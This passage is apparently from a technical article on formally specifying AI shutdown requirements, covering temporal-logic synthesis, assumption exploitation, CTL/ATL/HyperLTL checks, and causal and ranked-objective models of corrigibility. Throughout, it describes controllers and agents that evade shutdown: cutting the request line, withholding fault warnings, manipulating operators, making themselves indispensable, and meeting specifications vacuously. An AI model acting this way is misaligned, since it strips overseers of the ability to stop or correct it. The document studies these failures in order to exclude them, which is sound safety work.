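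The protection depends on the form of the shutdown requirement. G(req → F off) is a liveness guarantee, so even under the strict reading, a system that keeps the alarm on need not satisfy it. A version with a deadline is a safety guarantee, which the system must still satisfy. This is another reason to prefer a deadline.

The strict reading also fails when two safety assumptions conflict. Suppose we add an output, call, and assume that the operator always approves one step after a call, G(call → X ok). If the system sets both alarm and call at step 0, one assumption requires the operator to approve at step 1 and the other forbids it. Either choice breaks a safety assumption, and from then on the system may do anything, including ignoring shutdown requests.

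### The well-separation check

Assumptions are well-separated if the system cannot force the environment to break them. In 2010, Klein and Pnueli studied this condition for GR(1) specifications, a fragment of LTL for which synthesis is faster. Maoz and Ringert later published a check for it, which Conner and colleagues have added to the synthesis tool slugs.

The check replaces all the system's guarantees with G F false, which nothing can satisfy, and then solves the synthesis game as usual. The system can then win only by making the assumptions false. If it can do so from at least one state that the environment can reach, the assumptions are not well-separated. The tool also reports whether the system can force the violation from the start or only from some later state, and whether the violated assumption is an initial, a safety or a liveness assumption.

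In the alarm example, the system can force the operator to violate the assumptions by sounding the alarm forever. The tool can also look for a small set of assumptions that causes this problem, which here includes both G F ok and the rule about alarms. The operator could satisfy G F ok alone by approving at every step, or the alarm rule alone by never approving.

The author can repair the assumptions by allowing for the alarm in the first one:

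G F (ok ∨ alarm) ∧ G(alarm → X ¬ok)

An operator who approves at a step exactly when there was no alarm one step before satisfies both new assumptions, whatever the system does. Either alarm is true infinitely often, or the alarms stop and the operator approves at every step from some point on. The new assumptions are therefore well-separated. The machines that keep the alarm on no longer comply, because with this operator the assumptions hold, but in a run without shutdown requests such a machine neither acts nor turns off. The three-state machine still complies because it never sounds the alarm.

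The check covers only the assumptions, so it can also flag harmless specifications. Under the strict reading, a guarantee that limits alarms to real faults would stop the system from exploiting the original assumptions, but the check leaves out that guarantee and still reports a problem.

### A robot that stopped trying

Assumptions can depend on the system in less obvious ways. Conner and colleagues tested their tools on a simulated robot that had to carry butter and bread from a kitchen to a dining table. Any movement could fail, for example because a door was closed. They wanted to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed, so they added a flag, pending, which becomes true when the robot starts a movement and stays true until a movement succeeds. They wrote this assumption as G F (¬pending ∨ X done), where done marks a successful movement.

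A movement can succeed only if the robot attempts one. One synthesized controller entered a loop of three states that it could not leave, in which it kept activating the action for putting an item down and never tried to move again. The flag stayed true and no movement succeeded, so the assumption was false and the controller did not have to deliver anything.

A system can also make an assumption about a person false. For example, a specification may assume that every open question to the operator eventually gets an answer. The system could open a question and never display it. The operator then can't answer, so the assumption fails and the system need not finish its work.

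Conner and colleagues also tried a version with no liveness assumption. It instead allows for failures in the guarantee, G F (goal ∨ failure), so the system has to reach its goal infinitely often unless attempts keep failing. They compared the options on six problems, using two encodings of the robot's actions. In these tests, only this version, without the pending flag, produced working controllers for every problem and both encodings.

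For the approval example, one could drop the assumption G F ok and weaken the last guarantee to G F (act ∨ off ∨ ¬ok). The system then has to obey shutdown requests even under the plain reading, because it can't force the operator to break the remaining assumption. The drawback is that endless failures of ok also satisfy the weakened guarantee, so the machine that sounds the alarm until a request comes meets the specification again, because its alarms keep ok false.

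Because of such cases, Conner and colleagues also audit each finished controller for loops from which it can no longer reach its goal. The audit takes time proportional to the size of the controller, which is at most 677 states in their examples. In their software, a failed audit stops the process, while a failed well-separation check only gives a warning. A controller can pass the audit and still stay forever in a loop that has an exit, so passing doesn't prove that every run reaches the goal.

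### Controllers that leave the assumptions possible

A specification that fails the well-separation check can still have a good controller, as the three-state machine shows, so another remedy is to keep the assumptions and restrict the choice of controller. Researchers call a controller anomalous if it meets its specification by preventing the environment from satisfying the assumptions. D'Ippolito and colleagues have worked on methods that avoid such controllers. Conner and colleagues mention work on "kind" controllers, which avoid exploiting badly separated assumptions when possible.

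Majumdar and colleagues require the controller to be non-conflicting, which means that after any finite part of a run, the environment must still have some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. This excludes the machine that sounds the alarm forever, because the operator has no way to approve infinitely often. It still permits the machine that sounds the alarm until the operator requests a shutdown. The operator can always make that request, which stops the alarm, and then approve at every step, although by then the machine is off for good. The condition requires that a continuation exist, so it is not a property of single traces, and no additional LTL guarantee can replace it.

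Requiring the controller to be non-conflicting also protects a shutdown rule with a deadline. Suppose a non-conflicting controller missed the deadline while the operator was following the rule about alarms. The operator could still continue in a way that satisfies all the assumptions, and the controller would then have to meet all its guarantees. This is impossible because it has already missed the deadline, so no such controller exists. The argument doesn't work for G(req → F off), because no finite part of a run violates that formula.

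The new algorithm is slower than the standard one and produces larger controllers. In a maze with three columns and twenty rows, the standard algorithm took 21 seconds to find a controller with 64 states, which blocked the obstacle. The new algorithm took 201 seconds to find one with 5,799 states that did not block it. The standard controllers blocked the obstacle in all five mazes of this type. When Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the obstacle jump over the robot, the standard controller for the same maze had 3,926 states and the new one had 6,000. Much of the original difference in size therefore arose because blocking is a simple strategy.

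The method assumes that the environment can use any opening the controller leaves. In one of the paper's examples, the robot leaves the obstacle a free path to its next corner, but the obstacle must first go back to recharge its battery, and the robot is in the way. People are even less flexible. A controller that silences the alarm for one step each night gives the operator a chance to approve, but the operator must be awake and quick enough to use it. If the operator always misses that chance, the controller never has to act.

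Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer proposed cooperative synthesis in 2015. As Majumdar and colleagues describe it, the method first looks for a system that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees. If none exists, it looks for a system that meets its guarantees when the environment cooperates in the right way. In the approval example, the first search fails because no system in the model can make the operator approve. A system that could do so would be worrying, because it would be deciding what the operator approves.

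### Computing missing assumptions

When a specification is unrealizable, software can suggest assumptions that repair it. Kress-Gazit and Torfah report that most methods repeatedly compute a counterstrategy and derive an assumption that excludes it. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) derives the assumption from a single play of the counterstrategy. The method combines the play and the existing assumptions in one formula, and puts the guarantees that the play violates in another. These formulas contradict each other, and a standard procedure called interpolation extracts a third formula that explains the contradiction in terms common to both. The negation of this third formula excludes the play and is the proposed assumption.

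Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions directly from the synthesis game, in two steps:

1. Find all states from which the system and the environment could still satisfy the specification if they worked together. Forbid every environment move that leaves this set.
2. If this is not enough, require fairness of some remaining moves: if the environment has the chance to make such a move infinitely often, it must do so infinitely often.

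The first step finds the unique smallest set of forbidden moves in polynomial time. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, so a fast method probably doesn't exist. The algorithm instead starts by requiring every move to be fair, then drops these requirements one at a time as long as the specification stays realizable.

They also require that some environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. In their example, the specification `out U in` requires the system to keep `out` true until the environment makes `in` true. It is unrealizable because the environment may never do so. Adding the assumption `F ¬out` makes it realizable, but only because the system can violate the assumption by keeping `out` true forever, and then `in` no longer matters. The two original assumptions about the alarm would fail this test too.

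They also want to restrict the environment as little as possible, though it is hard to define what "as little as possible" means. In one of their examples, taken from a hardware project, a system must eventually grant every request but may not give a grant immediately after a cancel signal or another grant. An environment that always sends cancel makes this impossible. The simplest repair is to assume that cancel never comes, G ¬cancel, but they reject it because the resulting system would ignore the signal. It is also enough to assume G(req → X F ¬cancel), which means that cancel is off at some point after each request. Their algorithm found an assumption that permits cancel signals, but they could not express it in LTL and had to present it as an automaton. An engineer would have to read the automaton to judge whether the assumption is realistic.

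### Assuming that nobody presses the button

The algorithm doesn't always avoid the simplest repair. For the shutdown specification that required work even after a shutdown, its first step forbids every request, which gives G ¬req, the disastrous repair described in the section on realizability. This assumption still meets all the criteria, because an operator can satisfy it by never pressing the button, and it forbids no more than necessary. It is also well-separated, because no system in this model can force the operator to make a request.

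People also write such assumptions themselves. A manual may tell operators not to press the button during a task, and an engineer may turn this into G(busy → ¬req), where busy is an output that the system sets while it has a task. The specification becomes

G(busy → ¬req) → G(req → X off).

A machine that is always busy and never turns off satisfies the specification, because either the operator never presses the button and there is no request to answer, or the operator presses it and the assumption is false. The strict reading gives the same result, because the request breaks a safety assumption when it arrives, one step before the system would have to be off. The engineer's assumption therefore excludes the situation in which a shutdown button is most useful.

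The table shows how the remedies deal with this machine and the earlier ones when the shutdown rule has a deadline. "Caught" means that the remedy excludes the machine or warns about the assumptions the machine exploits.

| System | Strict reading | Well-separation check | Non-conflicting synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm forever, ignores requests | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Alarm until a request, then off | Missed | Caught | Missed |
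| Alarm and call together, then ignores everything | Missed | Caught | Not covered |
| Always busy, ignores requests | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Always off, where the guarantees permit it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The third machine exploits safety assumptions, whereas the non-conflicting condition concerns liveness assumptions.

The vacuity test catches the machine that is always busy. Replacing off with false turns the specification into G(busy → ¬req) → G ¬req, which the machine also satisfies, so the proof does not depend on off. But a machine that pauses for one step in a million and obeys a request only during that pause would pass the vacuity test.

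A more reliable solution is to take the shutdown rule out of the implication:

shutdown guarantees ∧ (assumptions → other guarantees)

The system must now obey the shutdown rule even if an assumption fails. The three-state machine in the approval example also meets this new specification, so it needs no changes. GR(1) tools accept only a single implication, but their users can still check whether the shutdown rule is realizable without assumptions, and later model-check the finished controller against the rule, again without assumptions.

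If the rule is unrealizable by itself, shutdown depends on something else. For example, a task may need up to five steps to reach a point where stopping is safe. The author can then allow five steps in the deadline, which makes the operator's maximum wait explicit, instead of assuming that nobody will request a shutdown. Similarly, a vehicle may be able to stop only if its brakes work. Assuming that they work is legitimate because it doesn't restrict the operator. But if the model includes brake wear, this assumption still needs the well-separation check, because the vehicle could wear out its brakes by braking constantly, and the rule would then no longer require it to stop.

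## When the system can influence whether the request is made

A specification that lists req as an input assumes that the system has no influence on it. For a real shutdown button, this assumption may fail, because the system may be able to disconnect the button or affect whether the operator wants to press it.

### A cut request line

To model the wiring, we split the request into two facts. The input press is true when the operator presses the button, and req is true when the signal reaches the system. We also give the system an output, cut, which blocks the line. One rule connects the three:

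G(req ↔ (press ∧ ¬cut))

The system cannot set press, but it can keep req false by setting cut. Consider a machine with a single state, whose outputs are work and cut:

{work, cut}, {work, cut, press}, {work, cut, press}, …

This machine meets the repaired shutdown specification from the section on realizability. No request ever arrives, however often the operator presses the button, so the machine never has to turn off. It works at every step, as the specification requires in runs without a request.

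A vacuity test would flag this machine, because G ¬req holds in the model. But suppose the machine leaves the line connected at step 0 and cuts it from step 1 onward. A press at step 0 arrives and turns the machine off. That run is an interesting witness, so the machine passes the test even though every later press is lost.

A better remedy is to write the duty on press instead of req:

(¬off W press) ∧ G(press → X G off) ∧ G(off → ¬work) ∧ ((G ¬press) → G F work)

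Suppose a system cuts the line at step n, before anyone has pressed the button, and has no other way to notice a press. It receives the same signals whether the operator presses only at step n or never presses, so it produces the same outputs in both runs. To comply, it would have to be off from step n + 1 onward in the first run and never turn off in the second, so no such system complies.

The formula therefore forbids cutting the line before the first press, even for one step, although cut does not appear in it. It also forbids jamming a radio signal or corrupting the message, if the model includes these possibilities. If the modeller wrote G(req ↔ press), the system in the model cannot interfere, and the proof does not apply to a real system that can. The argument also needs the ban on turning off before a press. Under G(press → F off) alone, a machine that has cut the line can comply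 by always being off.

A machine with a camera pointed at the button could cut the wire and still satisfy the requirement by turning off when the camera detects a press. A synthesis tool that treats press as an ordinary input may return such a machine even if the real system has no camera, because the tool assumes the system can read every input. The specification's author has to either use a tool that supports hidden inputs or model-check a finished machine whose transitions depend only on req.

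An agent trained with ordinary rewards can learn to block shutdown requests or to provoke them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a grid in which an agent walks to a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere in the grid disables these requests. If the designers penalise refusing a request, the agent does best by making a detour to press the button. If they reward accepting one instead, it does best by going back to trigger requests. The designers could also penalise pressing the button, but in a more complex environment they may not know all the ways of blocking a request.

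Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse any request without penalty. The reward for each action is then the value it would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. Suppose that reaching the target gives a reward of 10, the detour reduces this by 1, and a request stops the agent half the time on the direct route. Going directly has a value of 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, and the detour has a value of 9. With Hudson's reward, going directly and accepting requests earns 10 + δ, more than any alternative. Hudson notes that this does not discourage the agent from blocking requests when blocking has no penalty, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the line reduces the agent's reward.

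### An operator who presses only after a warning

The duty on press still assumes that the system cannot influence the press itself. To drop this assumption, we add an input, fault, which is true when something has gone wrong, and an output, warn, which tells the operator about it. The operator cannot see faults directly and presses the button exactly one step after a warning:

¬press ∧ G(warn ↔ X press)

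An honest controller warns one step after a fault:

{work}, {work, fault}, {work, warn}, {work, press, req}, {off}, …

A silent controller would obey a request in the same way, but it never gives a warning:

{work}, {work, fault}, {work}, {work}, …

Nobody ever presses the silent controller's button, so the controller meets the requirement to stop when the button is pressed, even though it keeps running through every fault. The line is intact. The rule about the operator is well-separated, because the operator can follow it whatever the system does, so the check from the previous section finds no problem.

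The author can add G(fault → X warn), which excludes the silent controller. But a controller that warns and then displays a reassuring message still complies, unless someone thought to add the message to the model.

A better requirement would be that a press remain possible, but LTL cannot express this (see the first section). The silent controller has only one trace over work, press and off, which is {work}, {work}, {work}, …. The honest controller has the same trace when no fault occurs. Any LTL formula over these three propositions that holds for the honest controller therefore also holds for the silent one.

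### Requiring that a press be reachable

In computation tree logic (CTL), which can express possibility, A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here". The requirement that a press stay possible while the system is on becomes

AG(off ∨ EF press).

The silent controller violates this at step 0, because no path leads to a press. The honest controller satisfies it, since a fault can always occur and lead to a warning. The exception for off is there because the honest controller gives no warnings after shutdown.

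A controller that gives accurate warnings but has cut the line also satisfies the formula, because the operator can still press the button. Replacing `press` with `req` excludes this controller. However, a controller that reports only every millionth fault satisfies either version, because some path contains a million faults. A machine that is always off satisfies the formula because of the exception.

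If the model leaves some of the system's choices open, the path may also depend on the system's cooperation. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman) calls this collaborative possibility. Its example is a memory protocol in which no processor should be permanently blocked from a memory cell. The CTL specification guaranteed only that the processors could cooperate to give each of them access. The corresponding guarantee for shutdown would be that the operator can make a request if the system chooses to allow it.

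### Requiring that the operator can force a shutdown

Alur and colleagues introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to express a stronger kind of possibility, which they call adversarial. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off means that the human has a strategy that leads to off whatever the other players do. To require this at every reachable state, we write

AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off.

The result depends on how the model represents the system. If the system may choose any output at any step, it can always choose to keep working, so the formula is false unless the button cuts the power directly. If the model contains a finished controller, which has only one move in each state, the formula describes what the human can achieve against that controller. The controller with the cut line then does not satisfy the formula, because no sequence of presses turns it off.

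The silent controller passes the ATL check because ATL treats the human as a player who may press the button at any step, and pressing it immediately is a strategy that leads to the off state. The operator can still shut the controller down, but the controller's silence has left them without a reason to do so.

We can ask for a strategy that shuts the system down after a fault and otherwise lets it work:

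⟨⟨human⟩⟩(G(fault → F off) ∧ ((G ¬fault) → G F work))

If the human's strategy may depend on everything in the model, the silent controller still passes, because the modeled human can react to faults that a real operator cannot see. The controller fails if the strategy may depend only on what the operator observes. A run with a fault at step 5 then looks the same to the operator as a run without one, so the operator must either press in both, which stops a healthy system, or press in neither, which leaves a faulty one running.

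This more realistic version is also much harder to check. Alur and colleagues show that ATL model checking is undecidable in general when players have only partial information, although one special case is decidable in exponential time. With full information, ATL model checking takes time linear in the size of the game and the length of the formula. The last formula combines several temporal operators under one strategy quantifier, so it belongs to the larger logic ATL*, for which model checking takes doubly exponential time even with full information.

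An author might instead require that the system have no strategy to prevent a shutdown, but this is weaker than requiring ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off. Suppose there are two buttons, and at each step the operator can press one and the system can block one. If they choose at the same moment, the operator may press the blocked button every time, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is false. The weaker requirement still holds, because the system cannot be sure of blocking the button the operator presses.

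### Comparing runs

Another approach requires that the system's behaviour not affect the presses. This is the counterpart of noninterference, the security rule from the first section. Finkbeiner (2025) notes in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that the security literature contains many variations of the rule.

The logic HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over traces, so that press_π means that press is true on trace π. One of the formulas that Clarkson and colleagues give is generalized noninterference. Adapted to the button, it becomes

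∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G(warn_π ↔ warn_π″) ∧ G(press_π′ ↔ press_π″).

For any two runs π and π′, there must be a third run with the same warnings as π and the same presses as π′. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that, in security, this condition lets a low-level observer attribute the system's output to nondeterminism alone.

This formula accepts the silent controller and rejects the honest one. The silent controller's runs contain no warnings and no presses, so any of them can serve as the third run. The honest controller fails when the warnings come from a run with a fault and the presses come from a run without one, because the third run would need a warning and no press, which the operator's rule excludes. The formula therefore forbids all influence on the operator, including by giving true information.

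Clarkson and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with password checkers, which have to reveal whether a password is correct. They permit that one leak and forbid the rest. For the button, we can permit the presses to depend on the faults:

∀π ∀π′. G(fault_π ↔ fault_π′) → G(press_π ↔ press_π′)

The honest controller satisfies this formula, but so does the silent one, because it never receives a press, whatever the faults. Its own runs do not show what the operator would have done after a warning, so the model has to include that information separately. We can add an input, ref, that stays the same throughout a run. When ref is true, the model runs an honest reference controller, and otherwise it runs the controller under test. The requirement is then

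∀π ∀π′. (ref_π ∧ ¬ref_π′ ∧ G(fault_π ↔ fault_π′)) → ((press_π ↔ press_π′) W (press_π ∧ press_π′)).

Given the same faults, the button must first be pressed at the same step under the controller being checked as under the reference controller, or never be pressed under either. The silent controller fails because a fault at step 1 leads to a press at step 3 under the reference but no press under the silent controller. A controller that provokes a shutdown with a false warning also fails. Thornley's condition relies on a similar baseline, the chance of a press if the agent leaves the button alone. Someone has to choose the reference, and a controller that warns of real faults sooner than the reference would also fail.

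In the table, the operator follows the rule about warnings, except in the ATL column, where the operator may press at any step.

| System | Duty on press | AG(off ∨ EF press) | AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off | Comparison with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns honestly, line cut | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Never warns | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Reports every millionth fault | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
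| Gives a false warning at step 0 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Always off, warns honestly | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Together, the duty on press and the comparison with a reference catch all five systems. The comparison uses only universal quantifiers, and Clarkson and colleagues show that formulas that don't mix ∀ and ∃ are the fastest to check, taking time polynomial in the number of states. They call the algorithm in their prototype, which handles a larger fragment, impractical for real programs.

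None of these formulas deals well with an operator who decides partly at random. Suppose a persuasive message lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.01. A press remains possible, so the CTL formula still holds. The comparison with a reference can fail even when the controller is honest, because the operator may decide differently in two runs with the same controller. Clarkson and colleagues left probabilities to future work.

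### A causal model of the shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the shutdown problem with probabilities and causes instead of traces. Their model contains a causal chain D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U:

- D₁ is what the agent does before the human decides whether to request a shutdown.
- H is the human's instruction, and H = 0 is a request to shut down.
- D₂ is the agent's decision about whether to obey.
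- S is the outcome, and S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down.
- U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

Each variable except the agent's decisions is a function of its causes and random noise. A policy π specifies the agent's decisions and so determines the probability of every outcome. In the button example, D₁ includes cutting the line and giving warnings, H is the button press, and S is the system being off. The model covers a single request. To apply it to a longer interaction, one can treat each step as a separate problem in which D₁ contains all the earlier decisions.

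The model separates D₂ from S because an agent that decides to shut down may leave subagents running. Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user does not want to leave, or open a new chat window after the user has told it to stop.

Carey and Everitt define obedience by imposing the request:

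P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The expression do(H = 0) means that we replace whatever normally determines the human's instruction with a fixed request and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The agent has to shut down with probability 1 after this request, even if the human would never have made it. A weaker condition, obedience on distribution, concerns only requests that occur by themselves:

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

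The condition requires zero probability that a request occurs and the agent fails to shut down. It holds trivially if no request ever occurs. A controller that never warns and has cut the button's line therefore satisfies it, because nobody presses the button. Forcing a press shows that this controller does not obey.

A less extreme agent might obey requests during the day and ignore them at night. If the operator works only during the day, the agent obeys every request it receives in normal operation, and only a request imposed at night reveals the problem.

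Model checking has the same two versions. If the model includes the operator's rule about warnings, a proof of G(press → F off) covers only the presses that the rule produces. An author can impose the request by declaring press an input, which removes the rule and lets press be true at any step. The original specification mistakenly imposed req, at the system's end of the line, instead of press. Tests of trained agents can also impose shutdown requests.

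### Vigilance and caution

The silent controller with an intact line is obedient, since it turns off whenever a press is imposed. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition on the human's decision. The human is vigilant if, for any information pa that the human may have,

E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa] implies H = 0.

U_{S=0} is the utility that would result if the agent shut down. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, given the human's information, it would be better than what the agent's policy leads to. The human may also request it more often than necessary. An agent ensures vigilance if the human is vigilant with probability 1 under the agent's policy, so this condition depends on both the agent and the human.

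Suppose a fault occurs with probability 0.2. Working is worth 1 without a fault and −10 with one, and being off is worth 0. The honest controller's operator shuts it down after a warning, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The silent controller's operator always sees a calm screen and never presses the button, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. A vigilant operator would press the button despite the calm screen, so the silent controller does not ensure vigilance.

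The result changes when faults are rare. If the probability of a fault is 0.01, the silent controller has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, compared with 0.99 for the honest controller. Given what the operator knows, letting the silent controller run is better than shutting it down, so an operator who never presses counts as vigilant. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. In this example, the controller withholds information about faults, but its policy is still permitted because the average outcome is good.

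They acknowledge that their conditions leave room for other kinds of manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the benefits outweigh the harm, a vigilant human need not stop it.

An agent can also make itself indispensable. If it takes control of the electricity supply so that turning it off would cause a disaster, even a vigilant human may leave it on. The third condition, caution, requires E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, meaning shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the human below the neutral level. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious.

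They prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof considers each piece of information pa that the human may have:

1. If shutdown would be better than what the policy leads to, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent shuts down. The actual outcome is then the shutdown, so E[U | pa] = E[U_{S=0} | pa].
2. Otherwise, the actual outcome is at least as good as shutdown, so E[U | pa] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | pa].
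3. Averaging over all the information the human may have gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
4. Caution gives E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

Obedience on distribution would be enough for this proof, since the first step uses only requests the human actually makes. Full obedience matters when the human changes. Carey and Everitt call a policy non-obstructive if, after specified changes in the human's values and behaviour, it still does at least as well as shutting down. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive for all changes that preserve vigilance exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Obedience is necessary because, if an agent would ignore an imposed request in some situation, we can construct a human who makes a request in that situation and suffers a large loss when the agent disobeys.

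The paper also gives an example of what goes wrong without vigilance. Under utility indifference, designers compensate an agent for being shut down so that it has no reason to avoid or seek a request. In the example, the human prefers shutdown half the time, and manipulation can stop the human from asking for it. The agent manipulates the human and then obeys every instruction, but the expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutting down.

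### Policies that shut down too often

An always-off machine is shutdown instructable if being off does no harm. It obeys every imposed request. It also ensures vigilance, even if the operator never looks at it, because it is already off and shutting it down could not improve the outcome. Its expected utility is 0, which counts as beneficial.

Carey and Everitt accept this. They allow a vigilant human to request shutdown too often. Their definition of shutdown alignment, a related property for agents that work without supervision, is equally lenient. A shutdown-aligned agent shuts down whenever this would be better for the human, whether or not it receives a request, and it may shut down at other times too. In one of their examples, an agent manipulates the user, works out from the distorted instruction what the user really wants, and does that. The agent is shutdown aligned even though it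 disobeys. If the user's values change so that only being obeyed matters, the agent's expected utility falls to −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

One of their theorems does exclude the always-off machine. Under this theorem, a shutdown-aligned agent must ensure vigilance and obey on distribution if it is cautious, is uncertain about the human's values, can bring about its own shutdown, and does not shut down indiscriminately, meaning P(S = 0) ≠ 1. The last condition is very weak, because an agent that is off in 999 of 1,000 runs satisfies it.

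### Objections to the causal definition

Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's utility function. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to their three conditions, but concede that it needs this function as an input. Corrigibility is meant to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong. Designers who had the correct function could build an agent that maximises it directly, and they would have much less need for a shutdown button.

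They reply that the definition is still a target for other methods. For example, AI advisers could debate the merits of an agent's plan to better inform the human, and penalties for irreversible effects could encourage caution. They expect some methods to fall short because vigilance must hold with probability 1. Because their definition concerns behaviour, one can test it without knowing the agent's intentions.

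Gunter and colleagues note that shutdown instructability rules out the temporary resistance that their own definition allows, including improper influence on the decision to shut down.

### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that the causal approach assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline. The paper's alternative gives the agent five separate objectives, called utility heads:

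1. U₁ rewards waiting for the human's decision and penalises acting without it.
2. U₂ penalises changes in the probability that the off switch works.
3. U₃ rewards true messages and penalises false ones.
4. U₄ penalises effects on a range of other goals, as a way of discouraging irreversible actions.
5. U₅ is the ordinary task reward, which lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. The weights decrease, with gaps large enough that success at the task cannot make up for acting without permission or lying. For example, with B = 1 and weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, an agent that waits scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2 in the worst case, where it lies, has a large side effect and fails at its task. An agent that acts without permission scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better.

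Nayebi applies this idea to a one-round game. The assistant sends a message and then acts, turns itself off, or waits for the human to answer "on" or "off". With suitable weights, every optimal assistant waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. It therefore meets the conditions of Soares and colleagues, except the one about subagents, which the one-round game does not cover.

Net benefit and corrigibility are logically independent in this game. In one example, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human always answers "on". A fully corrigible assistant waits, tells the truth, receives permission and causes a loss of 2. In another example, the action is worth a small positive amount and shutdown is worth 0. The assistant disables the switch and acts, which benefits the human but is not corrigible.

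This does not contradict Carey and Everitt's theorem. The human who always answers "on" is not vigilant, and shutdown at −1 violates caution. Nayebi recovers net benefit by assuming caution and a vigilant human and then citing their theorem, whereas Carey and Everitt require the agent to ensure vigilance. Unlike the claim of corrigibility, the claim of benefit still depends on comparing the human's utilities.

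The truthfulness objective doesn't require the assistant to volunteer information. An assistant that sends no message has told no lie, so it receives the full reward. Nayebi recognises that a true message can omit something crucial and relies on the penalty for side effects to limit the damage. Among the true messages that remain, the assistant chooses the one with the best expected task reward, given how the human will respond. If the task reward leaves out the damage caused by faults, staying silent about a fault may be the best choice.

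The guarantees are also weaker over many rounds. Nayebi's bound on net benefit is informative only if the expected task reward while the agent behaves safely is at least B at every step. Since B is also the maximum reward per step, the expected reward must be exactly B each time, and the formula then allows no error in learning or planning. The proof also requires the safety margins to exceed a bound on all later rewards. Adjusting the weights can achieve this only if the agent values each step less than half as much as the one before. Otherwise, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

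Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions. Limiting the check to a fixed number of steps makes it feasible. The result does not rule out a full check of the finite machines in the examples above, because a model checker can explore all their states.

Both approaches need an attentive human. Carey and Everitt concede that constant supervision may be impractical. Nayebi's assistant asks permission before every action, and the game assumes that someone always answers. If the operator is away, the assistant does nothing until they return.

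## Constructing a controller that meets the requirement non-vacuously

A synthesis tool builds a controller directly from its specification, without a programmer who might notice that a requirement is too weak. Fisman and colleagues argue that checking a specification is even more urgent when it is the only input to the design. Several methods are meant to keep tools from returning degenerate controllers, either by selecting among the controllers that satisfy the formula or by getting more information from the designer.

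### Why synthesis tools return useless machines

Ordinary synthesis accepts any machine that satisfies the formula. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) lists several goals for a desirable system, including cooperation with the environment, and finds that traditional LTL synthesis meets only one of them, correctness.

Tools then use whatever freedom the specification leaves to make the result small. Bloem and colleagues first compute a strategy, then use the choices it leaves open to build a small circuit. For the shutdown draft, the smallest circuit keeps `off` permanently true and needs no memory or connection to the button.

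*LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (Balachander, Filiot and Raskin, 2023) reports that, for the two-client arbiter from the first section, Acacia-Bonzai, BoSy and Strix all returned a machine that ignores the requests and serves the clients in turn. The demonstration website for Strix suggests three extra formulas to prevent unrequested grants. With these, Strix produces a better arbiter, but it has nine states and is more complex than necessary.

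### Requiring witnesses during synthesis

Bloem, Chockler, Ebrahimi and Strichman proposed non-vacuous synthesis in 2017 and extended it in *Vacuity in synthesis*. Their method requires every trace to satisfy the formula φ. For each strengthened version of φ, it also requires an interesting witness, a trace that violates the stronger version:

A φ ∧ E ¬φ₁ ∧ … ∧ E ¬φₘ

Here φ₁ to φₘ are the strengthened versions, and A ("on every path") and E ("on some path") are the quantifiers from CTL. For the shutdown draft, the condition becomes

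A G(req → F off) ∧ E F G ¬off ∧ E F req.

The middle part requires a trace on which the system stays on forever from some step. The last part requires a trace with a request. Every machine has such a trace because the operator sets req, so we can drop this part.

The method extends bounded synthesis, which fixes the number of states and leaves the outputs and transitions open. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints, then fills them in. The constraints for the A part work as follows:

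1. The tool translates ¬φ into an automaton that accepts the violating traces. For the shutdown draft, the automaton can start watching at any request that arrives while the system is on. It accepts if it can keep watching forever without seeing off.
2. The tool pairs each state of the automaton with each state of the machine. A pair is accepting if its automaton state is.
3. The solver gives every reachable pair a number. The number must increase on each step out of an accepting pair and must not decrease on any other step.

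If an accepting pair lies on a loop, its number would have to be larger than itself, so suitable numbers exist only if no run violates φ. The solver rejects a machine that is always on, because the pair "watching, On" leads back to itself. If the machine is always off, the automaton never starts watching, so the solver can number every pair 0.

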